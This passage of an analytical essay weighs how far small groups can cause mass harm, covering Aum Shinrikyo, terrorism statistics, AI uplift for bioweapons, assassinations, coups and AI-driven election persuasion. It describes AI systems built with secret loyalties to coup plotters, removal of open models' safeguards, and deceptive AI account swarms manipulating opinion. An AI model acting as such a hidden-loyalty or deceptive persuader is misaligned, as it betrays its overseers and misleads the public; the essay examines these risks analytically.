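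All this can support opposite conclusions. One is that mass killing must be hard, since the cult had more money and patience than almost any terrorist group and still failed to cause mass death. The other is that a less eccentric group might do better, since Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty. Danzig's team warn in their study's summary, which Wittes (2011) reproduces in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, that early failures may be a sign of later success, since the cult kept trying after each one. This fits the cult's chemical work, where persistence eventually produced a weapon that killed people. It fits the biological work less well, because a more competent group would have had to do better than the cult at several steps at once.

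The sample is also tiny. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, described Aum as the only group that had ever tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Danzig compared such cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless and one is loaded, but a single case can't show how many such cults would prove deadly.

### How often attacks get much bigger

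There is far more evidence about terrorism in general. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young analysed more than 19,900 attacks in 187 countries between 1968 and 2004. They found that attack sizes follow a power law, and Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) developed the finding in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. In a power law, the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^−α, and a higher scaling exponent α means that large attacks are rarer. For deaths, the fitted exponent is about 2.4, but the fit covers only attacks that killed roughly ten or more people.

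The share of attacks that kill *at least* x people falls more slowly, in proportion to x^−(α−1), which here is x^−1.4. Of the attacks that reach a given death toll, 10^−1.4, or about 1 in 25, therefore reach ten times that toll. (Using 2.4 in place of 1.4 gives 1 in 250, but that compares attacks with exactly 100 deaths to attacks with exactly 10.)

The table applies the curve to 1,000 attacks that each kill at least ten people. For comparison, the last column uses a thin-tailed exponential curve with the same average of 35 deaths per attack.

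| Deaths, at least | Expected attacks, power law | Expected attacks, thin-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |

The two curves give nearly the same probability for attacks that kill 100 people, so someone who had seen only small attacks could hardly tell them apart. At 1,000 deaths, the probabilities differ by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. The power law gives some support to both sides of the argument, because a group that has killed ten people will usually not kill a hundred, but very large attacks will happen if there are enough attempts. Under the power law, the 1 in 25 attacks that reach 100 deaths account for about 40% of all deaths.

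Clauset and colleagues present their results as evidence against the conventional view that the worst attacks are outliers, different in kind from the rest. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares attacks with earthquakes. Small and large earthquakes lie on the same kind of curve and come from the same physical process, so seismologists can learn about the rare ones from the common ones. The Tokyo attack's place on the curve for terrorist attacks depends on whether one counts deaths or injuries. With 13 deaths, it is barely within the range that the curve fits. Clauset and Young list it beside the September 11 attacks because it injured thousands.

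The last row of the table deserves little trust. A million deaths is about 350 times the 2,823 that Clauset and Young give for New York on September 11, and there are no data that far out to check the curve against. A small change in the exponent, from 2.4 to 2.2, would make the row's figure ten times larger.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) discusses two explanations for why attack sizes follow this curve. In one, militant groups merge and break apart, and larger groups carry out larger attacks. The other, from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, is a contest between terrorists and states. If the planned death toll grows exponentially with preparation time while the plan's chance of survival shrinks exponentially, the exponent is one plus the ratio of the failure rate to the growth rate. An exponent of 2.4 then means that about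 62% of plans fail in the time it takes the planned death toll to double.

In this model, halving the failure rate would lower the exponent to 1.7, and of the attacks that reach a given toll, 1 in 5 would reach ten times that toll, rather than 1 in 25. A modest improvement in attackers' chances of completing an attack could therefore matter a lot. But the 2009 paper acknowledges that researchers know very little about the social and political processes involved, and that many different mechanisms can produce a power law.

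### Weapons that spread by themselves

The database consists mostly of bombings and shootings, in which attackers kill only the people they reach. The same is true of attacks with sarin, and of those with botulinum toxin and anthrax, which don't normally pass from one person to another. Even if Aum's biological programme had worked, the cult would have had to expose every victim itself.

A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort by the attacker, who does not need to reach a crowd or have an organisation large enough to do so. This is why people who worry about mass killing by small groups worry mainly about pandemics, and why statistics on past attacks may be a poor guide to that risk.

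Contagion doesn't make the earlier steps easier, though. Attackers still have to obtain or make an organism that is both deadly and good at spreading, and Aum was bad at working with living organisms. They are also likely to catch it themselves. People respond to epidemics by isolating the sick, avoiding one another and developing vaccines, which can end the outbreak. Killing every human being with a pathogen would be much harder still.

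### Whether AI removes the obstacles

AI could most obviously have helped Aum get expertise while keeping its work secret. The cult couldn't recruit a bacteriologist without risking that the recruit would go to the police. A group with a capable AI model can get expert answers without recruiting anybody. It might also get a franker assessment of its progress than Asahara got from his lieutenants. It is less clear whether the model can also replace years of laboratory practice.

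*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this directly. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but those tests can't show whether a beginner would ask the right questions or could carry out the instructions by hand. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that together model the process of engineering a virus. One group could use LLMs, while the other had only the internet.

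The share of people who completed the core tasks did not differ significantly between the LLM group (5.2%) and the internet group (6.6%). The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that LLM access made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

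This is good evidence against assuming that a model's high test scores will turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But the trial ran in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. The participants were also novices, whereas Aum had a virologist, a doctor and trained chemists. A model might help an experienced scientist get past a particular problem even if it can't make up for a beginner's lack of practice, but the trial didn't measure this.

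OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes known weapons from novel ones. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for biology in its system card, a safety report published with the model in February 2026. This does not necessarily mean OpenAI has found that beginners can now make such weapons. When it first applied the level to a model, in July 2025, it did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive proof.

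Both levels are about creating a weapon. Aum's chemists made sarin, a known chemical weapon, in the early 1990s without AI, and the group's two sarin attacks killed 21 people. At least for chemical weapons, a model could reach the High level and still leave its user roughly where Aum was, with a lethal agent but no good way to kill thousands of people with it.

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, in which they imagined that the attack had happened and asked how it came about. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, discussed it in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He thinks such an attack will happen eventually, and that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about biological and chemical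 attacks than about cyberattacks, because there is less open research on them and no major incident so far. He mentions an attack in India whose planners consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin.

Casper expects the danger to come mainly from open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, and from closed models whose developers protect them badly. The developer of a closed model can watch for users who keep asking about dangerous biology and cut them off. Such monitoring might frighten a group as the land-fraud arrests frightened Aum, but nobody monitors a model that runs on the group's own computer. Casper says that removing an open model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosts about 15,000 models with their safeguards already removed, and that open models trail the best closed ones by only about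 six months.

Casper makes a strong case that dangerous advice will become easy to get, but it has less bearing on practical skill or delivery, where Aum also failed. The pre-mortem defines a major attack by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. Another attack on the scale of Aum's Tokyo attack could meet them, so Casper's prediction could come true even if nobody had solved the problems that kept Aum from killing thousands.

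## Killing leaders and seizing governments

Adversaries who can't attack many people might cause more harm by targeting a few powerful ones. A head of state looks like such a target, since one assassination could in principle change the government of millions of people. There is a lot of evidence on whether assassinations do this, because people tried to kill a national leader about twice a year on average between 1875 and 2004.

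### Attempts that killed and attempts that missed

Assassins tend to strike when a country is already in trouble. War, for example, more than doubles the chance that somebody will try to kill the leader in a given year. A government that falls after an assassination might have fallen anyway, so it is misleading to look only at what happened after famous assassinations.

To estimate the effect of a leader's death, Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Whether a bullet hits is largely luck. In 1939, bad weather stopped Adolf Hitler from flying, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train, 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. If success is close to random, countries whose leaders died should otherwise be similar to those whose leaders survived, and later differences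 between them should come from the death.

The two economists searched newspaper archives and found 298 attempts on national leaders, leaving out plots that were never attempted and coups. Their main analysis covers the 251 cases in which the attacker used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. To check whether success looked random, they compared successful and failed attacks on eight characteristics of the countries and leaders beforehand, including democracy, war and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference in eight could easily be chance.

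In democracies, killing the leader made no measurable difference to the country's institutions. In autocracies, a transition to democracy by the following year was 13 percentage points more likely if the leader died than if the leader survived, and later changes of leader were 19 percentage points more likely to happen lawfully. The effect on democracy was still visible after ten years but had faded considerably after twenty.

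The effects on war depended on whether the country was already fighting, and on what scale. In small conflicts since 1946, the leader's death made the fighting 33 percentage points more likely to intensify. In wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths, it seemed to make continued fighting 25 points less likely, but that evidence is weak. The leader's death had no clear effect on whether a new war began.

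These are large effects for a single death, so assassination can change a society. But the assassin has little control over the change. About three-quarters of attempts fail, and a failed attempt may slightly strengthen an autocrat's hold on power. Averaging over successful and failed attempts, Jones and Olken estimate that an attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by only about three percentage points. They regard this estimate as more speculative because it compares years with attempts to years without any, and attempts don't happen at random.

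### Three studies of militant leaders

Governments have killed or captured the leaders of many terrorist and insurgent groups, a practice researchers call decapitation. Studies of whether it works appear to directly contradict each other.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan published the best-known sceptical study in 2009. She examined 298 cases (coincidentally the same as the number of assassination attempts) and judged only 17% successful, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. She concluded that removing a group's leader often prolongs the group's life. Two articles in one 2012 issue of *International Security* reached the opposite conclusion. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* found that governments were more likely to defeat an insurgency when they removed its leader, and Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* found that terrorist groups were several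 times more likely to end after losing theirs.

| | Jordan | Johnston | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 298 cases of leaders targeted, 1945–2004 | 118 attempts in 90 insurgencies, 1975–2003 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 |
| Which leaders | Top leaders and the level below | Top leaders | Top leaders |
| Comparison | Groups that kept their leaders | Attempts that failed | Groups that had not lost a leader |
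| What counts as success | Group inactive for two years | War ends, or government wins, that year | Group ends, however long it takes |
| Main result | 17% successful | Government victory 32 points more likely | 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of success. A group that loses its leader, weakens and breaks up five years later is a failure by Jordan's test and a success by Price's. Price complains that Jordan's two-year deadline amounts to requiring a "silver bullet". Jordan (2012) answers in *Article Review 15*, her review of both articles, that if a group ends ten years after its leader's death, something else may have ended it. Both are right, so the definition alone can't settle the matter, and it doesn't explain the whole difference in results. About 30% of Price's decapitated groups ended within two years, well above Jordan's 17%,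 but Jordan's cases included deputies, whose loss probably matters less.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Jordan found that groups that kept their leaders collapsed more often than groups that lost them, and The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70% of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed. But enemies have more time to catch the leader of a group that lasts forty years than the leader of one that falls apart in its second year. Long-lived groups are therefore more likely to lose a leader at some point, even if the loss does nothing to prolong their lives. Price's method largely avoids this problem because it compares the risk of ending among groups of the same age and counts a group as decapitated only after it has lost its leader.

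Johnston borrowed the hit-or-miss method. Of the 118 attempts he studied, 46 removed the leader, and he compared these with the failures. This method deals best with the objection that a government catches leaders when it is already winning. Jordan replies that a test of whether the policy works should also include groups that nobody targeted, and that a group whose leader survived one attempt may have lost a leader in another. She also points out that his data stop in 2003, before many strikes that didn't destroy the group.

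Losing its top leader probably shortens a group's life, and the claim that it prolongs the group's life has the weakest evidence of the three main claims. But most groups survive the loss. In Johnston's data, an insurgency has about a 5% chance of being defeated in an ordinary year, and removing its leader adds 32 percentage points, which is a big improvement but still leaves most groups fighting. Johnston also says that decapitation works better as part of a wider campaign than alone.

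### Who can be replaced

Price names two conditions for decapitation to work: the leader must be important to the group and hard to replace. Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, met both. The police captured its founder, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992, and its bid for power collapsed. In Sri Lanka, the communist JVP relied on Rohana Wijeweera for both strategy and operations. After his capture, his subordinates couldn't carry out his plans.

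Jordan thinks many groups are harder to break because they have become bureaucracies, whose offices, ranks and succession rules keep working when people die. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept internal records even though they could fall into enemy hands. Such record-keeping makes a group easier to spy on, but it also helps the group survive the loss of its leaders. Jordan and Price both found that decapitation had little effect on groups more than twenty years old. Popular support also helps groups survive, since it provides money and new members no matter who is in charge.

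Authority can also be spread so widely that there is no obvious person to kill. Jordan found that groups that were already decentralised withstood the loss of leaders better. Johnston doubts that a group gains anything by breaking into small cells after losing its leader, since the cells then struggle to communicate or organise large attacks. These claims can both be true, because a group that was already decentralised has had practice working without a centre.

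The same considerations help explain why killing an autocrat has more effect than killing an elected president. A president shares power with a legislature and courts, and everybody knows who takes over. Under personal rule, the system's survival may depend mostly on the ruler's own decisions.

### Sarajevo

A crisis already under way can also make one death matter far more. On June 28, 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Less than six weeks later, five great powers were at war.

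Princip's shot triggered the war and explains why it began that summer. A murder in Bosnia could grow into a war between Germany and Britain because of the alliances, the plans for rapid mobilisation, and a series of decisions by governments that could have chosen differently. Assassins had killed the king of Portugal in 1908, the prime minister of Spain in 1912 and the king of Greece in 1913, but these similar killings took place in different circumstances and no general European war followed.

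Jones and Olken remark that their results, taken literally, suggest the First World War might have begun even if the archduke had survived. This is weak evidence about 1914, because he was an heir, not a ruler, and so isn't in their data, and because an average over 251 attempts can't rule out that one of them started a war that would otherwise never have happened. But Sarajevo doesn't show that a person with a pistol can start a world war at will, since Princip had no control over the conditions that made his shot matter. An adversary with better information might wait for such conditions, which would be a real advantage, but it would still have to predict how several governments would respond.

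### Iran after Khamenei

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The loss of leadership was about as extensive as any state has suffered in recent decades. According to The Irish Times' *Khamenei is gone but Iran’s system is built to endure* (2026), a strike on a meeting in Tehran also killed about 30 key officials, including the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime.

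Conditions inside the country also looked favourable for an uprising. Human rights groups estimated that security forces had killed more than 7,000 people during protests in January, and President Donald Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Hindustan Times' *Khamenei’s death shakes Islamic Republic, Iran switches to survival mode* reported that some people celebrated his death in the streets, but that there was no sign of an attempt to seize power in the first days. The remaining leaders had been preparing for his possible assassination since the previous June's air strikes.

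Fox News' *Khamenei’s death opens uncertain chapter for Iran’s entrenched theocracy* also describes the constitution's succession procedure, in which a temporary council takes over and a body of clerics called the Assembly of Experts chooses the next supreme leader. Khamenei's son Mojtaba was supreme leader about a week after the strike.

The Islamic Republic therefore survived, but its government may not work as it did before. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that Mojtaba did not appear at the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July or send a written message. By August, Israeli officials were saying that he had been badly wounded in the strike that killed his father. Israel was a party to the war, so its officials' account needs some caution. *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*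 (Perry, 2026) adds that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures thought the Revolutionary Guards might now dominate key decisions. If the Guards do, the killing shifted power within the regime towards its armed forces, which is not the outcome Trump asked for.

One case can't overturn the finding about autocrats, and this one doesn't really conflict with it. Jones and Olken estimate that killing a ruler who has been in power a long time raises the short-run chance of democracy by 20 percentage points, so even on their figures most such killings would not produce a democracy. It has also been less than a year since the death, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the bombing.

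The Irish Times' analysis gives a good reason why the regime held. The Shah's government fell in 1979 because the army fractured and a nationwide opposition was ready to replace it. In 2026 the security forces stayed united and kept obeying the regime after its leader was killed, and the opposition had no organisation.

### Coups as a problem of coordination

A coup is the clearest case of a small group seizing a whole state. A few dozen plotters may take over a country of tens of millions in one night, often with very little fighting. They can't have overpowered the army, so it must have given way for some other reason.

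The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is mostly a coordination game. Officers want to end up on the winning side and to avoid a civil war within the army, so each tries to guess what the others will do. If nearly everyone expects the coup to succeed, nearly everyone goes along with it and it succeeds. Singh rejects two common accounts, that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, in which officers back the side they prefer. His book draws heavily on interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana.

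A simplified version of one officer's choice (not Singh's own) shows how this works. Let p be the probability that the coup succeeds, L the cost to the officer of having backed a failed coup, and M the cost of having opposed a successful one. The expected cost of joining is (1 − p)L, and the expected cost of resisting is pM. Joining is therefore the safer choice when

p > L / (L + M).

If backing a failed coup is as bad for the officer as opposing a successful one, the officer joins once success looks more likely than not. If backing a failed coup is three times as bad, because it means execution rather than early retirement, the officer needs to be more than 75% sure of success. The formula leaves out the officer's opinion of the plotters. Real officers do have loyalties, but a loyal officer who thinks everyone else has already changed sides may see little point in dying for the government.

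Coup plotters used to rush to the radio station because a confident broadcast announcing that the army had taken control let them tell every officer the same thing at the same time, and each officer knew that the others had heard it. Singh calls this "making a fact". Generals succeed more often than sergeants because they can call meetings and issue orders that likewise shape what everybody expects.

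Succession rules help a government survive for much the same reason. After a leader dies, every official has to guess whom the others will obey. A constitution that names the successor, or the body that chooses one, settles this in advance. An assassination doesn't change who is next in line, whereas successful coup plotters install their own choice.

A leader who commands the army may still fail to seize control if soldiers and citizens don't cooperate. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had legal command of the army when he declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent soldiers to the parliament. Enough legislators got in to vote the order down, and he lifted it about six hours after announcing it. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who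 carried out their orders half-heartedly.

### Could AI replace the people a coup needs?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this protection may not last. Seizing or keeping power has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and technical staff, a small group could seize or keep power without those people. The argument is about systems much more capable than those of 2025. It concerns people using AI to take power, whereas in Carlsmith's disempowerment premise humanity as a whole loses power to the AI systems.

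Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways the danger could arise. In the first, a head of state or a company's leader openly deploys AI systems that obey them personally, in place of human staff who would have owed some loyalty to the law. In the second, somebody builds a secret loyalty into an AI system that is then used throughout the government or army. If AI systems help to build their successors, they may pass this loyalty on. In the third, a few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anybody else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and they use it before others catch up.

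Singh's account strengthens the argument in one respect. Unlike human soldiers, military robots that run the same system and share the same loyalty don't have to guess what the others will do. Automating only part of the army could also be enough, because if the remaining human officers see that the plotters reliably command a third of the country's forces, many may decide that the coup will succeed and join it.

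The main difficulty in using AI to seize a government is that it still requires human cooperation, though mostly at an earlier stage. Before machines can replace the soldiers who might refuse an order, people have to buy, test and arm them, and decide who commands them. Generals and legislators have obvious reasons not to give one person control over all the machines, and they would have years to object. Rival parts of the state may also have their own AI. Even a group that initially seized power would have to run the country, including collecting taxes and operating power stations, and it could do this without much human help only if automation were already very advanced.

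This objection to the open route is strong but incomplete. Each step towards automation may look sensible on its own, and fear of a foreign rival may push governments to move faster than they would like. The objection is much weaker against secret loyalties, because the people who approve a system can't refuse to help a plotter if they don't know that the system obeys one. The danger from secret loyalties depends largely on whether independent inspectors can find them in an AI system before the army relies on it.

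Davidson and his co-authors recommend such inspections, along with rules requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and wider sharing of advanced capabilities so that no small group has them alone. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument can't be checked against past cases. History does support the premise that human reluctance matters, as it did in Seoul, and a government that automates its army without replacing that check would give up one of its main defences against a coup.

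## Persuading one voter and changing an election

An election can change who governs without anyone killing a leader or winning over an army, but changing its result usually means changing a great many voters' minds. AI systems have become very good at changing one person's mind in one conversation. The effect on an election depends on how many people will have such a conversation and what they do afterwards.

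### Experiments on single conversations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders included crowd workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

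A conversation with a randomly chosen crowd worker moved opinions 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did, one with a debater 8.3 points more, and one with an AI about 13 points more. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the groups that talked to humans. In the fourth experiment, people were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI's effect was more than three times that of canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

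AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

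Two large studies came out in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers found that extra training could raise the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a leading OpenAI model from 2024. A few rich companies are therefore unlikely to remain the only ones with persuasive AI.

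In the other study, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The candidate results in the table below come from *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the study.

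| Study | What people rated | Immediate effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of it after a month (one model) |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | US presidential candidates | 2–3 points | About a third of it after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

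Views of candidates shifted much less than views of policies, and voters in a presidential election choose between candidates. Most Americans already had firm views about Trump and Harris, while few people have thought hard about any given policy. The effect on views of candidates was still larger than that of ordinary political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

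The effects last too long for participants merely to have been humouring the researchers, but they fade a lot. By the 2026 follow-up, about 15% of AI's effect remained and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Getting people to take part

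Participants in all of these experiments were paid to have the conversation. A campaign has to find its own audience, and most people would rather not argue about politics with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides persuasion into two steps. A voter has to receive a message and then accept it, and laboratory studies measure only the second step.

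The researchers ran survey experiments with about 10,400 people and found that two of Anthropic's Claude models were roughly as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign ads. They then tried to recruit people for conversations with a chatbot. Nearly $200 of advertising on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. Offering participants $1 lowered the cost per conversation from $3.68 to $2.64. Recruiting paid survey-takers on Prolific cost $2.39 each. Assuming that each conversation had a lasting effect of five percentage points, as in their experiments, the researchers estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads.

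The claim that chatbots are cheaper is weak. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey carries over to the real world. They used the lowest answer, 1%, because campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to be overconfident. But they assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. With the median answer of 14% for ads, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The "votes" in these estimates are also changes of opinion on one policy, whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower state-resident fees at public colleges.

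Their finding about exposure is more reliable. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) had a conversation in which they typed at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have conversations and 57,000 voters would be persuaded. Conversations with Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would persuade 5,500.

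AI has since become better at the second step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models and found that they shifted attitudes more than standard campaign ads did. This doesn't mean people have become more willing to start the conversation.

### How many conversations would move a national election?

An illustrative example shows how much participation matters. Suppose 150 million people vote for one of two candidates, and somebody wants to move the margin by one percentage point, or 1.5 million votes. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 750,000 have to switch. If a conversation leaves a lasting switch in 1.5% of the people who take part, the number of participants needed is

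750,000 / 0.015 = 50,000,000.

That is one voter in three. The 1.5% is an assumption, but it is near the top of the range the American experiment suggests. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, a repost of a news report, says one in 35 people who had not planned to vote for Trump switched after talking to a pro-Trump bot, and one in 21 switched the other way after talking to a pro-Harris bot. If a third of those switches lasted a month, the rate would be between 1% and 1.6%.

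Recruiting voters would be a bigger obstacle than money. At $2.64 each, 50 million conversations would cost $132 million, and American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 election cycle, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. But the campaign couldn't buy that many conversations at that price, because only about 1.3 million people would take part even if all 150 million voters saw the ad and responded as people did on Meta. About 20,000 of them would switch for good, which would move the margin by less than three hundredths of a point.

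A campaign could avoid most of the fading by waiting until the last week. If nearly 5% of participants switched, as they did immediately after the pro-Harris conversations, and voted before switching back, the campaign would need about 16 million participants instead of 50 million. But it would have to reach them all within days, while other campaigns were also competing for their attention.

The example assumes that every participant votes, but only about 64% of eligible Americans did in 2024. If participants were no more likely to vote than other eligible people, the campaign would need 78 million of them rather than 50 million. Persuading a supporter of the other candidate to stay at home changes the margin by half as much as persuading them to switch, because it removes one vote without adding one.

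Opposing campaigns can both use AI. If they reach similar numbers of people with equally persuasive models, their effects will largely cancel out, even if each conversation works very well. A campaign gains an advantage only if it persuades people more effectively or reaches more of them than its opponent does.

Unlike the adversary in the earlier example, who already succeeded nine times out of ten and gained little from more skill, a persuader who succeeds 1.5% of the time has a lot of room to improve. If every conversation produced a lasting switch, 750,000 participants would be enough, and at Meta's response rate about 85 million people would have to see the ad. Such a campaign would be very large but not impossible. Low participation is therefore a strong protection against AI as persuasive as today's, but a much weaker one against AI that could persuade nearly everybody. Nobody has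 shown that such an AI is possible, and Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2025 study that there may be hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

### Companies that already have the audience

The companies that run popular chatbots don't need to advertise for participants, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that if everybody comes to rely on the same few AI systems for persuasion, power may shift to the companies that build them, because those companies can decide which positions their models argue for. Such a company would be a critical node, since one change to its model could affect every conversation at once.

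Slipping a slight bias into a chatbot's answers about subjects such as tax policy seems to be the most plausible way for AI persuasion to reach a whole electorate. But that chatbot would probably persuade less than one told to win an argument, and the large effects all come from models that were told to persuade. Journalists and rival companies could also check for the bias by putting the same questions to the chatbot thousands of times and comparing the answers. They would have more trouble detecting a bias that appeared only for certain users, or only in the last few days before a vote.

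### When a few thousand votes are enough

Many elections are much closer than the example assumes, and a small number of voters in one place can decide them. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If 269 of his voters had switched, the result would have changed. At a lasting switch rate of 1.5%, that would have taken about 18,000 conversations with people who were going to vote for him. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes in total, and losing all three would have left the Electoral College tied. Reversing those results would have taken about 21,500 switches and 1.4 million conversations, or one conversation for every eight voters in those states.

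A well-funded campaign could reach these numbers, so the argument from 50 million conversations doesn't show that AI can't change an election. But the 18,000 figure can be calculated only in hindsight, because nobody knew in October 2000 that Florida would be decided by 537 votes. A campaign that spread its effort over all the states that looked close would have needed far more conversations, and opponents concentrate on the same states. Unlike a fraudster, who keeps whatever each victim pays, a campaign gains nothing from the votes it wins if it still loses the election.

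As another rough illustration, suppose an election's margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between a ten-point win and a ten-point loss. Someone who can move the margin by a tenth of a point would change the winner in 1 election in 200, and someone who can move it by a full point would change 1 in 20. A small effect can therefore decide a close election, but an adversary with only a small effect can't choose which elections it decides.

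### AI in the 2024 elections

AI caused widespread alarm before the many national elections of 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review of the evidence, cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale.

The measurable effects were small. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of the American election, though it warned that this was partly because there was too little data to measure such an effect. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect this pattern to continue because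 most people will still consume little political news and AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them.

The reviews are good evidence against the fear in 2024 that fake videos and images would overwhelm voters. They are weaker evidence about conversations with chatbots, because counts of fact-checked posts don't include private chats and the models of 2024 were less persuasive than those that beat the debaters.

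*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a different danger. A swarm is a large group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, and adjust to how people respond. Older bot networks were often detectable because they posted the same message many times, but each account in a swarm can write something different. The accounts could, for example, join a local parents' group, spend months chatting about schools, and then make an unpopular opinion look like the view of most members.

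The possibility of swarms is a serious reply to the sceptics. A swarm would avoid the problem that Chen and colleagues ran into, because it joins conversations people are already having, so nobody has to agree to talk to a chatbot. It would also work partly by making people misjudge what their neighbours think, which the experiments on one-to-one argument don't test.

But the paper is a warning about what swarms could do and doesn't measure whether one has changed any votes. Schroeder and colleagues say that the ultimate impact "is not predetermined". Two of them, David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, also led the 2025 *Science* experiments, so they know the measured effects well. A swarm has to avoid detection for months, and its accounts have to attract enough attention to matter, which most social media accounts never do.

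### Romania's annulled election

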